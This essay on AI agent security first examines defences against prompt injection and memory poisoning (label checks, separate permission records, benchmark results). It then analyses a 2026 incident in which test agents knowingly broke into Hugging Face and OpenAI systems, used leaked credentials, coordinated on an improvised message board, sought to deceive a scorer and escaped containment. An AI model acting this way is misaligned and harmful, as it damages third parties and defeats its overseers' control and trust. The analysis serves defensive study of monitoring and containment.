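*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) protects stored data by keeping its labels. The planner runs once per request and writes the whole plan before any tool runs. Software then checks the labels along every branch and either runs the plan unchanged or rejects it. The planner never receives the results and cannot try again if the plan is rejected.

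SPA stores each result with its labels and a description that the planner wrote before the result existed. Later planners see only the descriptions. On Friday, the planner could learn that Monday's session had stored the electricity company's account number and write a step to retrieve it. The number would come back with the newsletter's untrusted label, so the check would block the payment.

AgentDojo starts every task with an empty memory, so Girrens and Wang split its 97 tasks into conversations of two to five requests and called the result AgentDojo-MQ. They planted the injections once, at the start of each conversation. These are the results with GPT-5.4 nano, a small model:

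| Test | SPA version | Utility without attack | Attack success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AgentDojo | No label checks | 53.0% | 0.4% |
| AgentDojo | Label checks | 29.0% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo-MQ | No label checks, planner sees stored values | 65.9% | 0.6% |
| AgentDojo-MQ | No label checks | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| AgentDojo-MQ | Label checks | 35.3% | 0.2% |

The label checks reduced utility by nearly half. They rejected the plan in about 53% of runs on AgentDojo and 45% on AgentDojo-MQ, usually because the plan passed untrusted tool output, such as the details of a legitimate invoice, to an action that required trusted input. With the checks on, later plans retrieved the right stored result in 89.9% of cases where it existed, so memory was not the main obstacle.

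The low attack success rates are weak evidence about memory poisoning. Even when the planner could read the stored values and there were no label checks, attacks succeeded in only 0.6% of runs, so the checks had very few successful attacks to prevent. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that these injections, which AgentDojo's designers wrote for single requests, barely test delayed attacks.

### Separate records, labels and learning

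The witnessed-request gate keeps authority in a record that the model cannot rewrite, while SPA labels every stored item. Researchers have tested other versions of both remedies:

| Remedy | Unauthorized actions | Legitimate actions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Log of permission changes outside the model (EAL-Bench) | 23.4% → 9.3% | 93.0% → 68.6% |
| Keep only permissions whose cited sources all have authority (EAL-Bench) | 23.5% → 7.3% | 93.1% → 53.2% |
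| Label each memory by its main source (AuthMem-Bench) | 16.9% → 0.0% | 39.7% → 40.0% |
| Label each memory by the least trusted source in the conversation (AuthMem-Bench) | 16.9% → 0.0% | 39.7% → 0.0% |

A separate record will be incomplete if the process that fills it misses something. In EAL-Bench, a model extracted each change before software added it to the log, and every permission the model missed blocked legitimate work. Copying the user's exact words avoids such omissions, but then a model has to interpret a growing number of old messages whenever it writes a policy. Wang and colleagues compromise by having a small model copy only the user's standing limits into a list. The list kept more than 90% of those limits, compared with an average of 17% for ordinary summaries. The list is still text that the agent reads, so a policy gate would have to enforce the limits.

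With a separate record, an agent cannot learn permissions from experience. After the user has approved the electricity bill six months in a row, the assistant may predict approval, but it still has to ask until the user sets a standing rule. This restriction seems justified. When Cerruti and colleagues fed agents' action logs back into their memory, the models created 171 permissions based only on those logs, compared with 4 when the added lines had no content. The agent can still learn facts and methods freely, including false ones, so the separate record would not stop Friday's payment if the user had never stated the company's account number.

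Labels would stop it, but they also limit how the agent can use legitimate lessons. Suppose a coding agent reads on a website that a certain command fixes an error, and saves this lesson for later. The lesson stays untrusted however often the command works, so under strict rules the agent can never run the command on its own. Loosening the rules is risky because the fake documentation that Zscaler found would produce a very similar lesson.

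Lessons that combine many experiences are the most likely to lose their trusted status. If each experience has an independent 20% chance of including untrusted text, a lesson drawn from ten of them has an 11% chance of staying trusted (0.8¹⁰). Labeling each claim by its main source avoids this, but a model has to identify that source. In the end-to-end test by Zhan and colleagues, the model's labels matched the reference labels 98.7% of the time, though an attacker would try to cause the remaining errors.

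Labels also don't show whether a permission is still valid. In EAL-Bench, when memory kept only permissions from authorized sources, it still contained false authority for 5.4% of unauthorized requests, because it misstated a real permission's scope or missed its revocation. An agent that pays bills from memory therefore needs both labels for the facts it uses and a separate record of what the user allows. The user could endorse useful lessons one by one, but reviewing dozens of notes a week would soon cause approval fatigue.

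## Agents that exceed their authority without an injected instruction

The inbox assistant goes wrong only when someone else's text misleads it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had planted an instruction to do so. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines about 1,300 transcripts from the incident. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI published its own technical report in August.

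### What the agents were permitted to do

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can turn a known flaw in a program into a working break-in. Each agent had to attack one target program and retrieve a flag, a piece of data that proves it got in. The instructions allowed it to use only one specified flaw. OpenAI ran each agent in its own sandbox, without direct internet access, and intended to keep them from communicating with each other. The agents could install software from an internal package store. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks to measure what the models could do.

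| Place | What the agents were permitted | What they learned | What they did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Package store | To install software | Other agents were using it too | Turned it into a message board and a route to the internet |
| Hugging Face, 10–13 July | Nothing | Login credentials that users had exposed online | Ran code on 41 production workers and downloaded four private code repositories |
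| OpenAI's research computers, 19 July | To work inside their sandboxes | Keys that earlier agents had left in the package store | Made themselves administrators and took control of a group of cloud servers |

Many of the tasks had no permitted solution. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs are impossible to break into through the specified flaw. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198.

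### From a request for help to an attack

On 8 July an agent concluded that its task was impossible and left a request for ideas in the package store. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

Within hours the agents had worked out how the benchmark generated its flags. OpenAI's version of the test checked only the flags, so submitting them would have earned full marks. But the agents had read the benchmark's published paper and wrongly inferred that a scorer would also read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the specified flaw. Hundreds of agents then spent days looking for ways to deceive this scorer.

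The agents were interested in Hugging Face because it might hold clues about the scorer. On 10 July an agent found working credentials and posted them on the board, and by the following afternoon agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers. About 700 agents took part, including more than 90% of the 533 that had already been on the board for at least four hours. Early on 12 July, many of the agents stopped running, for reasons the investigators could not establish. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day.

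OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were responsible. It found out because of an alert set off by the events of 19 July, which it considers separate from the Hugging Face attack. In one test run, agents took control of the machine running their sandbox and moved on to connected machines. In another, agents based on a different internal model used the leftover keys. They also opened entry points that may have exposed part of OpenAI's research systems to the internet.

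### Why they joined

Wijk and colleagues used a model to classify the reasons that 100 agents gave in their chains of thought, the text a model generates before it acts. All 100 had joined during the busiest hour, and an agent could give more than one reason.

| Reason for joining | Agents |
| --- | --- |
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
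| Shared credentials or infrastructure | 66 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The scorer was the main motive for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions. It is unclear which motive mattered more, because the two overlapped and the investigators had no time to check the classifications carefully. They also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had run about 5% of the agents in the incident, to read the transcripts. In one case it described an agent's malicious change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that the agent had disguised it. An internal research model had run nearly all the other agents, and the investigators could not query it. OpenAI also set the scope of their work and could redact non-public information.

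There is better evidence that the agents knew they were exceeding their authority. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Wijk and colleagues found no agent in the samples they checked that concluded the attack was part of its task. One agent recognized the activity as malicious and did not take part. Another considered emailing a researcher to ask for access to a private dataset. It first asked the other agents for consent, and ethical objections ended the plan.

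Hardy's compiler overwrote the billing file because it had no way to distinguish whose authority it was using. These agents had correct information about the limits of their authority and exceeded them anyway. A clearer boundary between data and instructions would not have prevented this.

OpenAI attributes part of the behavior to training, which sometimes rewarded agents for going outside a task's limits to finish it. Agents probed forbidden infrastructure increasingly often during one of the training runs behind the internal model. Agents with harder tasks and more room to reason were also more likely to join the board.

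This test was unusual because it involved impossible tasks and lacked filters, but similar behavior occurs elsewhere. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies. OpenAI describes milder cases from its internal work, including one in which a model tried to get into other employees' computing environments without a good reason.

### Which parts of the split still apply

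The equation for the strict split, *A*(*u*, *d*) = *A*(*u*, *d′*), doesn't specify which actions are acceptable. An assistant that sent $480 to a stranger every morning, regardless of what was in the inbox, would satisfy it.

Source labels have the same gap, because a planner that has read only trusted instructions makes tool calls with a trusted label even when it decides to look for a way around those instructions. Labels could still have blocked some later steps in July. The Hugging Face credentials came from the open internet, so a rule that requires trusted arguments would have rejected them, just as it rejects an account number from a newsletter.

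Credentials also make it hard to separate information from authority because they are both. An agent that reads a working password can use it even if nobody decided to give it access. For this reason, the Air Force withholds unlocking codes from the people who guard its weapons. A company can likewise keep credentials out of everything its agents can read, or tie them to one device so that a copy doesn't work elsewhere.

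Limits enforced outside the model don't depend on the agent's motive. A policy gate that permits connections only to the target program blocks an attack on Hugging Face whether the idea came from a hostile web page or from the agent itself. OpenAI had such limits, and when one agent tried to reach the internet directly, the network controls blocked it. But the package store could reach the internet, and the agents used it as a confused deputy, getting it to make requests that they couldn't make themselves.

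The store failed all three of Anderson's requirements for a gate. It gave the agents a route around the network controls, agents made themselves its administrators, and it was too complex for OpenAI to have verified, since it contained previously unknown flaws. It was also the common cause of two failures, because it let the agents reach both the internet and one another. OpenAI concluded that it needs several independent controls for each security objective.

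An agent with its own reason to escape is also a harder test for a gate than one following an instruction hidden in text. The July agents searched for gaps for days and shared what they found. Even a perfect gate would not have prevented all cheating, since an agent could use the normal channel to submit a flag it had worked out improperly.

### Messages between agents

The messages on the board were untrusted data because neither the user nor OpenAI wrote them, but many agents acted on them. One agent became a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments, which other agents divided and passed on. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work that originated with the coordinator.

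For those agents, an assignment could work just like a prompt injection. The agent that first asked for help had received no such message, so the harmful aim arose without an injection but could spread through assignments. The sender did not need to deceive anyone, since most recipients already aimed to beat the scorer.

Some agents gave up their own tasks for the group. For experiments to learn how the scorer worked, coordinators recruited agents with little computing budget left. The experiments would probably make these agents fail. One recruit reasoned, "We should obey collective." OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official collaboration tool, and it thinks this habit carried over to the improvised board.

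The agents also built a system of authority among themselves. They announced holds to ask others to wait and vetoes to forbid a step. One agent that had obtained credentials for a cloud service noted that no hold applied and treated this as permission to use them. Another announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto, and went ahead when none came. Both agents took the lack of an objection as approval, as the two F-15 pilots over Iraq had done with each other.

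Anyone could post under any name. After one agent accidentally impersonated another on 13 July, some agents began signing their messages cryptographically. At least 19 posted keys, and they sent 429 signed messages that day. A signature could show that the same agent had written two messages, but it did not give that agent the right to authorize an attack. In the witnessed-request gate, by contrast, the tags can be traced to the user.

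Developers who want agents to cooperate could apply the rule of thumb from the inbox. When an agent acts on another agent's message, it should have no more authority than the sender, and the sender should not be able to pass on authority it never had. An agent on the board could then share a fact about the scorer, but assigning another agent to attack Hugging Face would not give that agent permission to do it. Software outside the model would have to enforce this, because many of these agents ignored limits they had correctly stated. OpenAI plans to train its agents to resist manipulation "over non-verified channels", which should make them harder to recruit but would not stop an agent that had already formed the aim before it arrived.

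### Containment and a central halt

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. The agents had been leaving notes for one another in the package store since May. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using the store as a message board, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. In early July, the store broke down under the load, and OpenAI found that agents had become its administrators. OpenAI rebuilt the store and resumed the tests on 7 July, and agents were exchanging messages again the next day. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not recognize the board's significance at the time.

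In August, OpenAI set new response targets. Software that monitors agents' chains of thought should notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they should pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

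But containment failed again in September. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that an agent reached the internet from a training sandbox and ran for two and a half hours.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes a stricter arrangement in which frontier training has no live internet access and OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October, reports that the testing agents found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between isolated tasks. Such tests can show that a barrier has a hole, but a test that finds nothing is weaker evidence that the barrier is sound, particularly if the tester is similar to the model the barrier is meant to contain. Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that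 GPT-5.6 Sol had misled them about the July agents.

Removing live internet access cuts off an information channel as well as a route for action, which is more than separating the two requires. This is practical in training, where developers can supply stored copies of web pages, but the inbox assistant still has to fetch today's mail.

The central halt is a system called Control Room. OpenAI's *Control Room* states that the system stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also does so if the system itself goes down. The 35 seconds exclude the time taken to notice a problem and decide. If staff used the full hour that the August targets allow, the halt would account for only about 1% of the delay. A one-hour response would still have helped in July, when the agents took almost 13 hours to get from a single worker to administrative access across several groups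 of servers.

Halting is one action that untrusted information can reasonably trigger. A mistaken halt wastes computing time, whereas a mistaken missile launch cannot be undone, so OpenAI can reasonably stop a test on weak evidence. The rule to pause unless staff can exclude a real problem reflects this reasoning. If false alarms are frequent, however, staff may learn to dismiss them, as users have learned to click yes on approval prompts.

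### What counts of cheating measure

Some evaluators now count how often models break the rules of a test. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, classifies a model as cheating when it goes outside the permitted scope or takes an action that the rules explicitly prohibit. AISI treats its cheating rates as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss some cases. NIST, the US standards agency, cautions that its figures reflect what its tool detected and are not an absolute claim about any model.

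A cheating rate doesn't measure how much harm the cheating would do, since looking up an answer and breaking into another company's servers could each count as one case. It also doesn't show how an agent would behave after finding hundreds of others with the same aim. Even a low rate can matter when many agents run in parallel, as tens of thousands did in July. If, for example, 20,000 agents each had a 1% chance of cheating, about 200 would cheat, and one agent was enough to start the main message board.

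A model's rate can also change with the instructions and software around it. When OpenAI repeated ExploitGym with the system prompt and software that its ChatGPT customers get, agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than 100-fold in some comparisons. A low rate for a released product is therefore weak evidence about the company's research models, which may run without those safeguards. The internal model behind most of the July attack was never meant for release, so a public ranking of products would not have included it.
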